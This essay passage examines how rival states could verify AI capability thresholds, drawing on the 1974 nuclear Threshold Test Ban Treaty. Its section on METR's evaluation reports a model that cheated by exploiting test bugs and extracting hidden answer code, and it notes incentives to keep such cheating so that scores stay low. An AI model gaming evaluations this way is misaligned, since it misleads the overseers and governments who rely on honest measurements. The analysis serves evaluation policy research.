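A threshold can give a rival reasons both to overstate and to understate its AI's capability. In a hypothetical case, B can shift its reported score by up to 8 points in either direction and wants to look as strong as it can without provoking A. It will report 79, just under the line, for any system with a true score between 71 and 87. A would therefore learn very little from a score of 79. It might ignore a system well over the line, or prepare to attack B over one far below it.

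### Outside evaluators, secret tests and inspection

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was among those calling for independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. As Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained to The Indian Express, the evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was still in training, and could test whether it had crossed agreed risk thresholds. That would make it much harder for a laboratory to choose a convenient model or date for the test.

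US regulation does not require such evaluators. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch, but no rule gives an outside evaluator a continuing role during development. The Chinese rules also apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public, so a model that B built only for its cyber forces might fall outside similar rules.

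Even if both countries adopted the idea, each would probably choose its own evaluators. Each would then have to trust the other's choice or send its own people into the other's laboratories, where they could learn how the other builds its systems. Zhao noted that Amodei had combined his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. Zhao thought Beijing would probably weigh the competitive consequences as well as the safety benefits.

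Another remedy is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. In its audit, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks and pointed to GDPVal, for which experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. It conceded that this takes a lot of resources. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, counts any organisation that hides some or all of its testing process as evaluating privately. Secrecy also hides mistakes in the test. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, outsiders could not have checked its faulty problems, and B would have had to take A's word that the test was sound.

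New questions also help less if they resemble the old ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new requests every day, yet Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the site could raise a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Each replacement set would have to be as difficult as the last, or a score of 80 would no longer indicate the same capability.

The choice of computers also matters, because B could copy the questions if the test ran on its machines, and A could copy the model if it ran on A's. Scher and Thiergart suggested a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from each of them. It could also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model, so that A could later check that B was using the model it had submitted, though B could still have a better model elsewhere. In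 November 2024 they estimated that this fingerprint check was one to four years from being ready, and they were unsure whether existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

Inspectors would have a better chance of finding such a model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) described ten ways to detect violations, including inspections of AI developers in which inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. B would have to consent to these inspections. Whistleblowers could report violations without B's consent, and Wasil and colleagues suggested rewarding them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. They also noted that B could respond with stricter secrecy and a smaller team.

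Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought both could be ready in under a year. The obstacle is political. The United States and China have held talks but have not announced any agreement to inspect each other's laboratories.

Even inspectors with full access might not uncover everything a model can do. Scher and Thiergart warned that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test has uncovered everything. A high score on a sound test is therefore stronger evidence that a system has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. This is a problem for A, whose promise to leave B alone relies on low scores being accurate.

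### Watching without access

If B refuses all of this, A has to judge B's progress from a distance. AI Frontiers argued that rivals cannot do this well enough to make MAIM stable. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a new algorithm can matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it. The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its technology, so it could provoke a crisis.

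The article describes two ways this could go wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new design and do nothing. These cases are hypothetical, and intelligence agencies may see more than outsiders know. The objection is also weaker if B has agreed to outside tests, because A then has more evidence than satellite images and intercepted messages.

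A needs neither spies nor B's consent to test models that B's companies have published. AI Frontiers noted that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. Anyone can download such a model and test it on their own machines, with their own questions, for as long as they like. This lets the tester make most of the choices listed at the start of this section instead of the developer. These tests don't show whether the company has kept a better model for itself, and a government worried about crossing a red line could tell its companies to stop publishing.

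## Disputes over what a score shows

Even if A and B agreed on the tester, the model and the date, and neither interfered with the test, they could still disagree about what the result meant. The United States and the Soviet Union had this kind of dispute over nuclear tests and didn't settle it until 1990.

### Kilotons from a seismograph

In July 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests larger than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Neither country had instruments at the other's test sites, so each had to estimate an explosion's size, or yield, from the seismic waves that reached distant stations.

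The magnitude of those waves rises with the logarithm of the yield, so seismologists used a formula of this form:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

Finding *a* and *b* required explosions of known yield. The United States had declassified enough of its yields to fit the formula for Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that applying American experience to Soviet sites without properly correcting for geology had made Soviet tests look too large.

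The rock under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the fast compression waves that arrive first. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and lets more of that energy through. As Evernden and Marsh explained, an explosion of the same size therefore produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

A small difference in magnitude corresponds to a large difference in yield. With illustrative rounded values of 4 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.74. If the same explosion in Kazakhstan registers a quarter of a unit higher, at 5.99, the Nevada formula gives about 310 kilotons, so a test exactly at the limit looks like a gross violation.

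This is close to what American officials saw. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, some Soviet tests appeared to be around 300 kilotons until 1977, when the Carter administration introduced a correction for geology and declared them compliant. Heritage, a conservative think tank, saw the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. The Reagan administration later told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden, a government geophysicist, and Marsh, a defence analyst, considered such charges mistaken.

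The evidence favoured the correction. Estimates calibrated with surface waves, which travel along the Earth's crust, put the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 at nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons. This suggests that the Soviet Union was building up to a limit and stopping there. But the Americans who accused Moscow of exceeding it and those who defended its record had started from the same seismograms, and neither group needed to falsify anything to reach its conclusion.

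The 1974 treaty required each country to give the other the yields of past tests from each geologically distinct area, so that both could calibrate the formula properly. But they were to exchange these data only on ratification, which the United States put off because it doubted that it could verify the limit. This delayed the exchange of data that could have settled the dispute.

### Measuring each other's explosions

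The two governments dealt with the problem by measuring each other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk in September. For each test, scientists from both countries lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gives the yield without depending on the rock that seismic waves cross to reach distant stations. They could then compare the result with the seismic reading for the same explosion. The two countries also exchanged the yields of several earlier tests.

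A new protocol followed in June 1990. It allowed each country to measure any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, using cables or seismic stations inside the testing country, and to send inspectors to any test planned above 35 kilotons. The Soviet Union also declared two official test sites when it ratified the treaty, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The declaration mattered because a calibration for one site may be wrong for another.

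The remedy worked, but the new rules did not enter into force until December 1990, 16 years after the treaty. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October.

The nuclear dispute was also easier to settle than one over AI would be. An explosion has a definite yield, so a better instrument could show who was right. An AI system has no single true score, because the score depends on the test conditions, and the dispute may be entirely about which conditions to use.

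### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. No public model METR had tested with the same harness had a higher detected rate of cheating.

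METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the lowest estimate put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest equalled nearly seven working weeks.

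If A had drawn its line at 40 hours and the model belonged to B, B would say that METR's usual rule gives 11.3 hours and that copying an answer is not the same as doing the work. A would reply that the model reached the goal it was given. A's argument is stronger if it fears attacks on its networks, because getting around the rules of a test environment is itself a form of intrusion. A might then treat the cheating as the most relevant part of the result.

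METR didn't consider any of the readings robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible way to assess a model, but it replaces the number with a judgement, which a rival would have little reason to accept from A.

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, also gives B an incentive to leave a model's cheating habit in place, because frequent cheating lowers the score. METR noted that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the two sides could argue about those as well.

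Even without cheating, the uncertainty is large. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The range extends a factor of about 2.2 in each direction, similar to the factor of two that the Reagan administration attributed to its seismic estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results from September 2026, when the test's organisers ran it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, as OpenAI designed it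 to.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the line were set at 80 percent, the harness alone would determine whether the model had crossed it, because every Standard result is below 80 percent and every Provider Adapter result is above it. A line at 50 percent would cause a different dispute, because the answer under the Standard harness would depend on the effort setting.

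B could say that only the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize would agree on that point. A could reply that B's engineers will use whatever harness works best, so the higher score is closer to what B can do. Comparing companies and judging danger call for different tests, and for a red line A's argument seems stronger, because A is worried about what B could do to it and doesn't need to rank companies.

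OpenAI had made much the same case two months earlier, though for commercial reasons. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the official harness for discarding the model's reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest moves once the record grew long. Changing those two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. A company selling a model wants the higher figure to count, but if it were trying to keep its country under a threshold, it could defend the official harness just as sincerely.

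People outside the dispute may not notice the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same comparison itself. A's allies could easily be misled in the same way during a crisis.

### When the test itself is wrong

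A benchmark can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43.

Suppose A had set its line at 65 percent on that tier, and B's system had solved 30 of the original 50 problems, or 60 percent. If the correction only removed seven problems that the system had failed, its score would rise to 30 out of 43, or 70 percent. If the system had solved all seven, its score would fall to 23 out of 43, or 53 percent. In either case, the system itself would not have changed. A could argue that the corrected test is the accurate one, while B could argue that it had accepted a line on the old test and that A had moved the line by changing the test.

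Corrections are more likely to hurt B than help it. Errors in an answer key usually cause correct answers to be marked as failures, so fixing the key tends to raise scores. Systems that had been safely under the line would then go over it.

Replacing a benchmark's old questions can lower a system's score. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39 percent on the version built from recent flaws. If a red line were set at 70 percent "on ExploitBench" without specifying the version, both governments would have a reasonable case. B could argue for using the lower score because it shows what the system can do with flaws it has never seen, while A could argue for the higher one because many real networks still have old flaws.

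### American tests of Chinese models

Governments already argue about scores, even though no threat depends on them yet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has evaluated several Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results of CAISI's first test of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". In November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American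 ones.

The clearest disagreement over numbers came in May 2026, over how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro model trailed American models. DeepSeek's own figures showed it to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, weighted each field equally, and fitted a formula much like the one behind Epoch's index. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

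Those margins cover random error, but the disagreement was mainly about which tests to include.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
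| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models score close together on the mathematics and science tests but far apart on the hacking challenges and the tests that outsiders can't see. DeepSeek's report featured the kinds of benchmarks on which its model did well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These are good reasons to trust CAISI's figure over DeepSeek's. However, nobody in China can check CAISI's private tests, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

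The head of CAISI's parent department had celebrated the center's earlier findings, which would make Chinese officials wary. But not all of its findings favor American models. It also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

In this dispute, the developer claimed a higher score than the rival government did. Under a red line, each side would want the other's score. If A had threatened to act once B came within six months of A's best models, DeepSeek's figures would show that B had crossed the line, and CAISI's would not.

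### Scores that came from a rival's models

The Chinese government does not appear to have replied publicly to CAISI's scores, but it has responded to an American claim about how Chinese developers achieved their results. In September 2026 three US agencies accused several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. In Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard.

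A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The word "apparent" suggests that a distilled model's score overstates what its developer has achieved. That may matter for predicting the next model, since a developer that depends on copying may struggle to take the lead. It matters much less for a red line, because a system that learned to break into networks from another system can still do so.

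B could also use the American argument in its own defence. If B's system scored 82, B could quote A's officials, who had said for years that such scores were borrowed and hollow. A would have to explain why such a score now justified sabotage.

### How far behind

Other estimates of the gap differ nearly as much as DeepSeek's and CAISI's do. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which compared Chinese open-weight models, the kind anyone can download, with the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only cyber skill. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison that used LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks.

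| Estimate | Basis | Chinese or open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported by CAISI | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| UK AISI, reported by NDTV | Open Chinese models against closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by The Business Times | LiveBench | 3 percent of the score |

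The estimates cover different models and months, so they don't all contradict one another. Some analysts thought the gap had almost gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overturned the view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in one ranking between July and September 2026 as American companies released new models.

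The gap between two models on a single index can change greatly within a month. In late October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the same Chinese model 47 points and the leading American one 65. A new American model explains part of the change, and Artificial Analysis had also changed its method. If A's line were "within ten points of our best system", B would have been over it in October and well short of it in November with the same system.

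Tests of cyber skill, which are closest to what A fears, also disagree. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so B could object that the public versions would have refused many of the requests.

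In November a commercial test of different models gave the opposite ranking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the Israeli firm A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash located 93 percent of the planted flaws in web applications, more than any of the five American models in the test. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found 86 percent. Each test environment had 14 flaws, so the two scores are equivalent to finding 13 and 12 of them. Both the commercial test and the joint evaluation could be right, because their targets also differed. A Security used web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences, while the joint evaluation used the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and a simulated company network. A government could quote either result, depending on whether it wanted to show that China was ahead or behind.

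### Why a rival may discount an honest number

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At the first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. American officials are suspicious too, and the newspaper described a pattern in earlier negotiations in which China claimed to be behind and won concessions on that basis.

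Each side would therefore give little weight to a score reported by the other. Suppose B's leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that their own laboratory has crossed the line, and A's testers announce that it has. If B believes that A would announce a crossing 90 percent of the time when one had happened and 50 percent of the time when none had, the announcement should raise B's estimate only to 64 percent. If B thought the false-announcement rate was 5 percent, its estimate would rise to 95 percent, even if A had run the same test.

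A's threat is more credible if other governments, including its allies, accept that B crossed the line. A therefore has a practical reason to want a test they trust, even if it is confident in its own.

### Fixing the rules before the result

The best answer to these disputes is a protocol that both sides agree on before either knows who would benefit. Each of the AI disputes above arose from something the parties could have settled beforehand. A protocol could fix the harness, the effort setting, and the benchmark version, and specify how to score cheating and how large an error margin a finding must clear.

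The margin alone would settle much of the dispute. If B counted as over a 40-hour line only when the whole 95 percent interval was above it, neither of METR's first two readings, with lower ends of 5 and 13 hours, would count as a crossing. But a system whose true horizon was 71 hours could also be judged not to have crossed. The two sides would still have to decide whether completing a task by cheating counts as success.

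Repeating the test would let A act on scores closer to the threshold. On the index, suppose the random error in one test has a standard deviation of three points and A wants at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing a system exactly at the threshold of 80. With one test, A could act only on a score of about 85. With the average of nine independent tests, it could act at about 82. But repetition does not reduce an error common to every test. If the Americans had averaged a hundred seismic readings using the Nevada formula, their estimate would have been more precise but still wrong.

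For that, A and B would need something like the Joint Verification Experiment. They could start with open-weight models that both already have, so neither would reveal a secret. Each would test the same models in its own laboratory under the agreed rules. If one got 74 and the other 70, they could find out why before a threat depended on the score. They would need several models of different strengths, because a single correction for the harness might not fit every model. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and 37 to Astra's best score on the semi-private ones.

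Parts of this already exist. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and fixed how much text each model could process in its agent tests. ARC Prize now publishes both harness results, clearly labeled. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can produce one set of results, though these two are allies and were testing a model from a third country.

A protocol would also need rules for things going wrong:

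- **Invalid results.** METR's case shows that a test may fail to give a usable number. If that counts as staying under the line, B benefits from a model that spoils the test. If it counts as crossing, A could threaten B over a model's bad habits. A repeat test with closer supervision would be a better default.
- **Disputed cheating.** Both sides would need the full records of each attempt, because someone has to judge whether the model solved the task or exploited a bug.
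- **Corrections.** If an error turns up in the benchmark, the corrected version could apply only to later tests, with the threshold recalculated on the reference models.
- **Small breaches.** The United States and the Soviet Union had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit in a year would not count as violations. A similar allowance would make A less likely to start a conflict over one point.

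The protocol would also have to expire or adapt much faster than the nuclear one did. The physics of an underground explosion didn't change between 1974 and 1990, but a harness can go out of date in months. If A and B renegotiated the rules every year, they would often know which of them a change would help.

A good protocol could settle whether B's system scored 82, but not whether a system with that score can shut down a power grid, unless the test were much closer to that task than a general index is. The nuclear negotiators had less of this problem because their treaty limited the yield of the explosion itself.
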